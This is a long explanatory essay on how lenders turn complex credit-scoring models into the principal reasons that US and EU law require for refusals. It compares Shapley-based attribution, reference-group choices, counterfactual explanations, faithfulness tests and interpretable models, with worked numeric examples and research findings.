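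The two lists can differ because the key factors explain a credit score and the principal reasons explain a lender's decision. Someone with a good score may be refused because of her income, which isn't in her credit report. According to the commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy Regulation B.

Ranking factors by their effect is less demanding than assigning each one a share, but it still requires a way to measure each effect, and the statute doesn't supply one. In the earlier three-factor example, a recent credit application ranked first by the alone measure and last by the removal measure. A lender could claim that either order follows the statute's definition.

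### The two sample methods

Regulation B leaves the choice of method to the lender, but comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. The first uses the average among applicants who only just passed. The second uses the average among all applicants. In symbols, if factor *i* earns her *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) points, her shortfall on it is

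average of *s*ᵢ in the comparison group − *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

The choice of group can change the main reason. Suppose a scorecard has three factors, higher points are better, and the pass mark is 60.

| | Payment history | Utilization | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average, applicants who just passed | 25 | 25 | 12 | 62 |
| Average, all applicants | 38 | 27 | 15 | 80 |
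| Shortfall, first method | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Shortfall, second method | 18 | 12 | 5 | 35 |

One method ranks utilization first and the other ranks payment history first, and the lender may use either. With three factors, both notices could list all of them. With a dozen factors and room for only four, the choice of method could affect which ones the applicant is told about. The first method seems better suited to explaining a refusal, since it compares her with people who were narrowly approved.

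For an additive scorecard, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in the reference population. The shortfalls therefore add up to the gap between the applicant's total and the group's average, so a lender could easily turn them into percentages, although the comment only calls for finding the largest.

### When a factor has no score of its own

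Both methods need a single score for each factor, which a model with interactions doesn't provide. In model 1, high utilization is worth either 10 or 50 points, depending on the payment record, so a lender has to decide how to combine these two values before it can compare the factor's score with an average.

The comment also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either sample method. This is hard to apply when neither sample method can be run. On a strict reading, the lender would have to choose a substitute benchmark, such as Shapley values or an additive model fitted to imitate the complex one, and different substitutes can disagree. On a looser reading, the two methods are only examples, and a lender's own method is acceptable if it accurately identifies the principal reasons. The looser reading fits the text better, because the comment begins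 by allowing various methods and never requires similarity. But under that reading, the lender has no test for which reasons are "principal".

A lot can depend on the substitute, as the earlier example shows. In that example, four marks add 60 risk points, but only when all four are present, and a fifth mark, a recent credit application, adds 20 by itself. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with all five marks has 80 points. Without the recent application, she would have 60 and still be refused. If any one of the other four marks were missing, she would have 20 and be approved.

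Suppose the lender extends the second sample method by calculating Shapley values against all applicants, nearly all of whom have none of these marks. The recent application gets about 20 points and each of the other four marks about 15. If the lender gives only four reasons, it will list the application first and leave out one of the four marks that decided the outcome. If it extends the first method instead, it will compare her with applicants who just passed. They all have 20 points, so they all have a recent application too, and that factor gets zero. The lender will then list all four marks that decided the outcome.

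The comparison with those who just passed works well here, but not in every case. Under model 3, only applicants with neither high utilization nor a missed payment pass, so each factor gets 30 points, although fixing just one would not have helped.

A lender could avoid some of these problems by citing a combination of factors as a reason. "High utilization together with a recent missed payment" is specific and accurate under model 1, and nothing in the regulation or the commentary forbids it. Lenders don't have to explain how factors affected the decision, but they may. It is unclear from the text whether such a pair counts as one reason or two.

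The commentary handles two simple kinds of non-additive decision without using averages. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a particular mark, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that mark. This resembles explanations that name a set of facts sufficient to guarantee the decision. If a lender uses a score followed by a human review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell in a gray band and the reviewer then refused her. Under each rule, the lender must explain the part of the process that settled the outcome. One could reasonably treat a model with interactions the same way, but no rule requires it.

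### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct advice about complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said lenders still had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form's checklist if it didn't accurately describe the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

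The withdrawals probably affect enforcement more than the content of the law. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. A lender still cannot omit specific reasons from a notice because its model is too complicated to explain, but the CFPB is less likely to pursue one that does. According to Morgan Lewis, the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

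In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, with effect from July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by another law firm, lists three main changes, none of them to the notices:

- The regulation no longer recognizes disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
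- Special-purpose credit programs, which serve particular groups, face new restrictions.

The first change may indirectly affect explanations, because lenders now have less reason to examine their models. A lender that worries about liability for disparate impact has to know which factors produce the difference between groups. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose that liability, and intentional discrimination through a proxy remains illegal.

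Banks also have to justify their models to people other than applicants. In 2011, federal guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty models, set out how banks should test and oversee their models. Three bank regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version still covers checks on whether a model is conceptually sound and whether its predictions match outcomes. But *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

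The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but apparently covers the boosted trees and ordinary neural networks that a bank might use to predict default. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. A bank that chose simple models to satisfy its supervisors therefore has less reason to do so now, but it still has the same duties toward refused applicants.

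### Europe: how different data would have changed the result

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and that a computer makes without human involvement, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

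Lenders often buy their scores from other companies. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such scores in case C-634/21, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit bureau can therefore owe people an explanation even when the lender makes the final decision on a loan.

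The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. This was in effect an explanation by shares, and an Austrian court found that it didn't let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, although the agency had rated her as not creditworthy in the assessment that led to the refusal.

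An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that she should get much more, including the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula. The CJEU instead gave her a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for not explaining it. A full set of Shapley interaction values would probably fail this standard too.

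The court then gave the example that the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This suits models with interactions much better than a list of each factor's share, because the company can change the inputs, run the model again and report the output without dividing it among the factors.

Suppose a European lender used the three credit models and refused anyone with 40 points or more. Under models 1 and 2, it could tell the applicant that either lower utilization or a clean payment record alone would have got her the loan. Under model 3, it would have to tell her that she needed both. Shapley values of 30 and 30 would not show this difference.

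Interactions still complicate this kind of explanation. If the lender changed only one factor at a time, the applicant under model 3 would learn that neither factor made a difference, so the lender has to look for combinations too. It also has to choose which changes to report, since a complete list would be no more concise than the formula. The judgment doesn't include guidance on how to choose. It presents this type of explanation as one that a court could accept, so companies remain free to offer others.

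Companies can't avoid the duty by calling their models trade secrets. They must show any material they consider protected to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the model.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organization that used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help applicants whose cases a loan officer reviewed. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. "Main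 elements" is closer to Regulation B's principal reasons than to a set of shares, and the article doesn't mention percentages.

Most of the act, formally including Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so an applicant would have difficulty using it before then.

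Many applicants may have to wait beyond that date, because the amended transitional rules apply the act to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly afterward. A lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for years, which gives it some reason not to redesign the model. The GDPR right that CK relied on has no such exemption.

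## How do lenders turn a complex model into a few reasons?

A US lender has to name the principal reasons for a refusal, but no rule shows it how to find them in a model with interactions. Large banks have settled on roughly the same procedure anyway, which FinRegLab describes in the framework it developed with them:

1. Choose an attribution method that suits the model. Lenders often use a version of SHAP called the Interventional Tree Explainer for gradient-boosted trees, and they tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks.
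2. Choose the reference group, the applicants with whom the lender compares the person it refused.
3. Calculate how much each variable contributes to the difference between her score and the group's.
4. Assign each variable to one reason in plain words, and add up the values under each reason.
5. Sort the reasons and report the top four or five.

The interventional version of SHAP fills in absent features without regard to correlation, so it assigns no importance to a factor that the model doesn't use. Some companies first tried training a linear model to imitate the complex one and then explaining the linear model. FinRegLab says lenders should not use this method for notices because it can't accurately measure the importance of individual variables.

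Lenders need the fourth step because machine-learning models often contain many versions of the same fact. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose largest values are these:

| Variable | Shapley value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
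| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Utilization today | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Average utilization, last six months | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

If the lender reported the top four variables, all four reasons would be about late card payments. Adding up the values within each category instead gives 0.7 for delinquencies, 0.2 for utilization, and 0.1 each for balances and bankruptcies, so the applicant learns about four separate problems.

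The result depends on how finely the lender divides its reasons. If it treated bank cards and retail cards separately, each would get 0.35, and a notice with four reasons would have to omit either the balances or the bankruptcy. Lenders differ in how finely they divide reasons. FinRegLab advises that correlation between two variables isn't enough to justify combining them, and that careless grouping can obscure how the model works.

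### Does adding up the values work?

FinRegLab considers it valid to add features' Shapley values together because they "can be summed and retain their meaning". This is true in that the reasons still add up to the whole difference in scores. But a reason's total may differ from the value it would have received if the lender had treated its features as a single factor from the start. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, warn that values for separate features can't in general be added to get the value of a group.

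In the earlier model, three factors add 60 points only when combined, so each has a Shapley value of 20. Suppose two of them measure delinquency and the third is utilization. Adding up the values gives delinquency 40 points and utilization 20. If the two delinquency measures are instead treated as one factor before computing Shapley values, delinquency and utilization get 30 points each.

The equal split describes this model better because neither reason adds anything alone, and removing either takes away all 60 points. Delinquency gets 40 points only because the developer recorded it in two columns. If the developer had used four columns, all needed for the effect, delinquency would get 48 points and utilization 12. A concept can therefore rank higher because the data contain more versions of it.

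Adding up the values of separate variables gives a reason a share of each interaction in proportion to how many of the interacting variables it contains. Treating each reason as one factor splits the interaction equally among the reasons involved. The two methods agree when only two variables interact. A reason that contains both variables gets the whole interaction, and if they belong to different reasons, each reason gets half. So if absent features are filled in without regard to correlation, adding is exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two variables. It can go wrong only when at least three variables interact and some, but not all, of them share a reason.

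Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value, fix the problem by averaging only over the orders in which the variables of a group enter consecutively. In the example, each delinquency variable gets 15 and utilization gets 30, so delinquency correctly totals 30. According to FinRegLab, some lenders have begun using Owen values to handle similar or correlated variables.

### The Wells Fargo method

Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo worked out reasons for models with interactions in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They calculate Shapley values for the declined applicant, D, with one approved applicant, A, as the reference. For a model with two factors and the interaction term *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, the contribution of the first factor is

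*E*₁ = *b*₁(*x*₁ᴰ − *x*₁ᴬ) + ½ *b*₁₂(*x*₁ᴰ − *x*₁ᴬ)(*x*₂ᴰ + *x*₂ᴬ).

In credit model 1, each mark adds 10 points alone and the interaction adds 40. When an applicant with both marks is compared with a clean applicant, her high utilization gets 10 + ½ × 40 × 1 × 1 = 30 points. Suppose instead that the lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more and uses as the reference an approved applicant who has also missed a payment. Utilization then gets 10 + ½ × 40 × 1 × 2 = 50 points and the missed payment gets none. Paying down her cards would remove the same 50 points from her score. When the reference differs from the applicant in only one factor, that factor gets the whole difference in score, including the interaction.

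When a model consists of many pairwise or three-way terms, the method handles each term separately and adds the results. A pair needs four runs of its term and a triple needs eight, so the calculation stays manageable for models with many features.

The paper tests the method on simulated credit card data with 50,000 customers and ten variables. The model is a neural network with monotone constraints on six of the variables, and the lender declines anyone whose predicted default risk is above 25 percent. The reference has a predicted risk of 1.6 percent, and one declined applicant has a predicted risk of 85.8 percent. In log-odds, these are −4.117 and 1.797, which leaves a difference of 5.914 to explain.

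Because several of the variables are strongly correlated, the paper also treats related ones as a single factor. Its separate values, added up, can be compared with the values for whole groups:

| | Separate values, added up | Group as one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts (three variables) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit (one variable) | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances (two variables) | −0.173 | −0.328 |
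| Utilization (two variables) | −0.025 | −0.018 |

The two inquiry variables get zero either way. Both columns add up to the same total and rank the reasons in the same order, so the shortcut would not change a notice in this case. But the value for age of credit differs by 14 percent, even though that reason contains only one variable. Pairwise interactions couldn't cause this difference, so the network must have interactions among three or more variables. The paper mentions only two pairs with a noticeable interaction, and each pair lies within a single group. A model with strong interactions between groups might produce larger differences.

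### The choice of reference group

The reference in the Wells Fargo example is far safer than it needs to be, with a risk of 1.6 percent when anything up to 25 percent would pass. By default, many SHAP programs use a random sample of the model development data as the reference. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants instead, while some use everyone who applied. Others measure how far the applicant falls below the highest possible score on each factor, partly because they can keep that reference when they move the pass mark. But a lender using this method can fault an applicant for falling short of a level that few approved people reach.

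Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference applicants matters. They simulated credit records from their own risk formula, trained gradient-boosted trees on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They treated balance, limit and utilization as one factor, because changing one always changes at least one of the others. For each refusal, they used 50 reference applicants who had barely passed. In one version they chose the 50 at random, and in the other they chose those most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees put them in the same leaf.

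Using a different reference changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent, so the choice of reference mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant had a seriously late account and was using 53 percent of her revolving credit. These are her main values in log-odds:

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
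|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly chosen applicants near the passing score also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so her utilization didn't count against her. The similar ones had all been late on a payment, but they used only 27 percent. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her as an extreme case. Still, both groups fit the first sample method in the commentary on Regulation B, so a lender could defend either notice.

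The age of her credit file shows even better what a list of separate reasons can hide. The simulated risk formula treats a new file as a good sign in someone with high utilization. Her oldest account is more than 24 years old, while the random near-passers' oldest accounts average less than seven. With that group as the reference, the second reason on her notice would be the length of her credit history. She would naturally conclude that it was too short, yet a notice that says only "length of credit history" would satisfy the commentary. Sudjianto and Burakov built in this interaction deliberately and don't suggest that real lenders would find it.

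The paper mainly proposes conditional weight of evidence, a measure with a different purpose. It is the change in the log-odds of default when the lender learns one characteristic after knowing the rest of the record. If 10 percent of people whose records otherwise match hers default, and her utilization raises the figure to 20 percent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the measure is log 2.25 = 0.81. Like removal shares, these values can fail to sum to the total. Two copies of the same delinquency record would each get zero, because neither adds information once the other is known. Sudjianto and Burakov say the measure isn't an adverse action reason, since it describes what the record indicates about default and not why her score fell short.

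### Checking a reason by replacing it

FinRegLab also describes a way to test the reasons before a lender sends them. The lender takes a rejected applicant, picks one reason, and replaces the values of all the variables under it with those of a randomly chosen top applicant. When the lender runs the model again, the predicted risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list or disappear. Repeating this with several good applicants gives an average effect and a margin of error.

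Replacing a whole group of variables at once is better than changing single variables, because the new values come from a real person and are consistent with one another. The test shows whether a reason works in the expected direction and how much removing it would help, but it can't confirm the reason's share. In credit model 1, replacing the missed payment lowers the risk score by 50 points, so the reason passes whether the lender's software assigned it 10, 30 or 50 points. In model 3, either mark has the full effect by itself, so replacing one changes nothing and both reasons would fail, although both are true.

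FinRegLab's own illustration contains an interaction. The lender replaces the late payments of the applicant in the first table with a clean record, and the values of her other reasons change too:

| Reason | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recent card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Utilization too high | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.11 |

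In an additive model with a fixed reference, the last three rows would stay the same. They rise because her problems partly overlap, as in a mild version of model 3. If the variables that FinRegLab doesn't list kept their values, the clean record would lower her risk score by 0.64, not by the sum of 0.70. The gap is small, and lenders don't have to print the number.

FinRegLab also suggests a more valuable check, which is to replace reasons lower down the list and see whether any would have improved the score more than those at the top. This would catch the earlier failure in which Shapley values put a recent credit application first and left one of the four decisive marks off the notice. Replacing the application lowers the score by 20 points, while replacing the omitted mark lowers it by 60. The lender would see that something was missing without needing a theory of how to divide the score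 among factors. It would also have to replace reasons in pairs to find overlapping ones like those in model 3.

### How good are the tools?

The replacement test came from a large comparison of explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with FinRegLab on real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They took 3,000 credit card applicants whose default risk was above 10 percent according to a boosted-tree model, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies each named the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression with few features to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds.

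The true reasons were unknown, so the explanations had to be tested indirectly. One test was to find other applicants who matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse those applicants too. Another test was to change the four features in the refused person's favor and measure how far the predicted risk fell.

| | Matching applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
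|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models: LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models: random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression: SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression: LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression: random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

The SHAP rows cover the four tools that selected the features with the largest harmful values. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, so they could select a feature that had helped the applicant, and they did worse on the complex models. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each applicant, was hardly better than choosing features at random on the complex models.

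These results are encouraging for lenders that use SHAP carefully. They are weaker evidence about notices because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions, so nobody could test the step from features to reasons. Even with the best tool, changing four features reversed only 15 percent of the complex models' refusals, partly because four features out of several hundred have a limited effect on the prediction and some of these applicants were far above the 10 percent limit.

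The good tools didn't always pick the same features, either. For the same applicant and model, two of the four best SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 out of four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. When Blattner and Spiess sorted the features into 14 broader categories, such as credit utilization or severe delinquency, the overlap on the complex models rose to about 2.3. Two lenders with identical models could therefore easily send the same person different reasons if they used different tools.

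### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

In the logistic regression results, SHAP did better than LIME at finding features that matching applicants had in common, but changing LIME's features lowered the predicted risk more. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies this kind of conflict. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaved for a particular input. The paper examines three common tests of faithfulness and proves that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

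The sufficiency test keeps only the factors that the explanation names and measures how much of the score remains. Comprehensiveness removes those factors and measures how much of the score is lost. These tests are closely related to the alone and removal measures, and they conflict for the same reason. In the earlier three-factor example, a recent credit application ranked first by one measure and last by the other, so a notice that gave the application as its only reason would do best on sufficiency and worst on comprehensiveness. The third test, infidelity, uses the attributions to predict how the score will change when the inputs change, and penalizes the squared errors.

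Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests measure different things. A list of factors could mean that the factors were enough for the decision, or that the decision depended on them. Until the lender decides which of these its notice means, the notice is neither faithful nor unfaithful. This seems right, and the same problem arose with "50 percent due to utilization".

They apply the idea to the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency raises them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The method splits the 4 equally, so history and utilization get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than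 correcting either named factor. If the utilization figure in the applicant's credit report was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

A notice with four reasons would list all of these factors, so the problem matters mainly when more factors count against an applicant than the notice can list. That is probably common in models with hundreds of features. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking reasons by their removal effects isn't a complete answer, because it would leave out overlapping factors like those in model 3. They propose no rule to replace Shapley values, but they conclude that a reference close to the pass mark better suits the purpose of a notice, because the applicant wants to know why she didn't qualify.

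### Would the reasons help her get approved?

A list of reasons can be faithful by some reasonable test and still be poor advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish the principal reasons US law requires from counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Principal reasons mainly justify the decision, because the applicant deserves to know what counted most against her, while a counterfactual gives her something to aim for. They note that neither of the commentary's two sample methods measures the distance to the pass mark.

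Their main objection, which applies to both kinds of explanation, is that people can't change one feature of their lives and hold the rest still. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and the notice tells an applicant only that her income is too low. If she finds a better-paid job, her income rises but her time in the job drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve together, and she may need a smaller raise than the explanation implied. Because the notice mentions only income, she may not know that changing jobs could hurt her application. The problem can arise even if the model is perfectly additive.

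Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice that was correct when an applicant received it in January may be wrong when she reapplies in the fall. Some scholars have suggested that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise and require the lender to approve anyone who makes the recommended changes. The steps that would qualify an applicant for an expensive loan may also differ from those that would qualify her for a cheap one.

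Blattner and Spiess tested whether the tools could find a practical route to approval. They asked companies to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year.

| Model | Average changes suggested | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Neural network | 137 | 27% |

The most successful tool for the boosted trees got 98 percent of applicants accepted, but it suggested an average of 235 changes. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. For the neural network, 43 percent of the suggested changes exceeded the largest change the researchers had observed in the same feature over a year.

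A person would have to do fewer things than the number of changes suggests. Paying off one card could alter dozens of features, including the card's balance, the person's total debt and several averages. The companies didn't have data on which features tend to move together, so their tools couldn't account for this. Even with this overlap, four reasons from a complex model probably wouldn't work as instructions.

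It is harder to know how applicants understand the reasons. FinRegLab reports that few lenders seem to test their wording on customers. Some have replaced technical phrases on their own initiative, for example writing "You are using too much of your available credit" instead of "high credit utilization".

### Errors and discrimination

Lenders can reply that notices have purposes besides advice. FinRegLab lists two others, helping applicants find mistakes in their records and discouraging discrimination. An applicant can do nothing to remove a past bankruptcy, which stays on her credit report for years, but if she has never been bankrupt, a notice that cites one lets her discover the error. Barocas and colleagues accept part of this reply, because lenders who named only the factors that are easiest to change could conceal that a decision had depended largely on something fixed, such as race.

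The reply justifies giving reasons that nobody can act on, but it doesn't justify ranking them by additive shares. Applicants looking for a serious mistake need to know which entries made a large difference. Under model 1, a false record of a missed payment lowers the score of someone with high utilization by 50 points, although its Shapley value is 30. Searching for errors also calls for more specific wording. FinRegLab observes that "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" is easy to recognize as false, but might lead people to pay their mortgage first and neglect other equally important debts. A broader phrase such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts" avoids that risk but makes the mistake harder to spot.

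Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues note that this works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. When a model relies on interactions, a truthful lender may give an incomplete reason without noticing. Suppose a model penalizes high utilization only in certain neighborhoods. If the lender compares a refused applicant with approved people from her own neighborhood, the explanation attributes the whole difference in their scores to utilization and none to the neighborhood. Her notice truthfully gives utilization as the reason, but it doesn't show that the same utilization would not have lowered her score in a neighborhood without the penalty. An examiner could discover this by changing the neighborhood in the model's inputs and running it again, but that requires access to the model.

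## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She favors interpretable models, whose restricted form (such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms) lets people follow how they reach their output. She contrasts them with black boxes, which are too complicated to follow or are kept secret by their owners, so someone has to explain them afterward.

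Her argument against explaining black boxes has three steps:

1. An explanation is a simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it and discard the black box. An explanation that is worth having alongside the black box must therefore differ from it for some applicants, and those applicants can't tell that theirs is wrong.
2. An imitation can match the predictions while using different factors. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, which US courts use to predict rearrest, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.
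3. People put up with these faults because they believe that black boxes predict better. But for structured data with meaningful features, the kind most lenders have, there is often no significant difference once someone has prepared the data well.

The first step holds for linear imitations such as LIME, but not for all explanations. "Your risk score would fall by 50 points if you paid down your cards" is exactly true of credit model 1, yet that sentence could not replace the model. A short explanation has to leave things out, but it is wrong only if readers take it to mean more than it does. Rudin partly allows for this, since she would accept many of these methods if people called them summaries of predictions.

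Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance much more by interpreting its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

The same thing could easily happen in credit. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, trained a readable equation to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. Its two most heavily weighted factors are the interest received so far and the total paid so far. A lender knows neither when deciding on an application, so the equation could help monitor existing loans but not approve new ones. Anyone who reads the equation can see this at once, although a SHAP ranking of a black box would probably have revealed it too.

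Rudin discusses two possible rules for decisions with serious consequences. The stronger would ban a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make organizations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the ban so that an organization would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That is nearly impossible, because someone may later find one. The reporting rule is more practical, since a lender can satisfy it by running an experiment.

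### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO invited researchers to predict which borrowers would repay and to explain the predictions. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that the data cover 10,459 applicants for home equity lines of credit of $5,000 to $150,000 and include 23 features from their credit records. The outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

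*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry from Rudin's group. The model sorts the features into small groups called subscales and adds up points within each. The feature External Risk Estimate is higher for safer applicants. A value below 81 adds 0.768 risk points, a value below 76 adds another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748, and below 64 another 0.782. Every applicant with a recorded value also gets −1.094 points. An applicant with a value of 33 therefore gets 1.799 points, and one with a value of 73 gets 0.269. Because the points for falling below each threshold can't be negative, a lower value never reduces the predicted risk.

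The model then combines the subscales into a final risk estimate. Like a small neural network, it applies a nonlinear function to each subscale's total before adding it to the final sum, so features in the same subscale can interact. FICO gave the entry its Recognition Award.

An even simpler model from IBM won first place in the challenge's empirical evaluation. FICO judged the entries by showing data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asking them to work out what each model would predict. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's model consists of two rules with three conditions each. It was right about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for the best model.

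Neither of these models is additive. In the IBM model, a rule with three conditions applies only to applicants who meet all three, and meeting two has the same effect as meeting none, so the model consists almost entirely of interactions. It is still easy to explain, because a lender can name the rule. Requiring a readable model is therefore different from requiring a share for each factor, and a lender can meet the first requirement without giving up interactions.

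The challenge results are weaker evidence about accuracy in general. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an earlier paper on the Duke entry, points out that each of the 23 features was already meaningful on its own, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. One feature, External Risk Estimate, is apparently a risk score from another model, so it may already include interactions that the entrants did not have to find. Losing two percentage points of accuracy also means 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants, which some lenders would consider a lot.

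### Many models with similar accuracy

Very different models can predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The effect is common in credit scoring because features carry overlapping information and much of what causes a default, such as a future illness, isn't in the data. Rudin and others infer that if the set of good models is large, it probably includes one that people can understand.

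The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a particular lender's data. It also doesn't show how switching models would affect individual applicants. If two models were right about 72 and 74 percent of applicants and never made a mistake about the same person, they would disagree about 54 percent of applicants. Real models share most of their mistakes, but replacing one with another of equal accuracy will still change some people's results.

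### The vendors' case

Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) takes the opposing view that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", and that this leads either to more defaults or to fewer loans for people who would have repaid. Zest sells machine-learning credit models to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

Zest gives no AUC or other measure of the accuracy lost. It reports that lenders who switched to its models could in many cases approve 40 percent more Black and Hispanic borrowers without more defaults. But this compares its models with the lenders' older methods, so it doesn't show what a carefully built interpretable model would have achieved with the same data.

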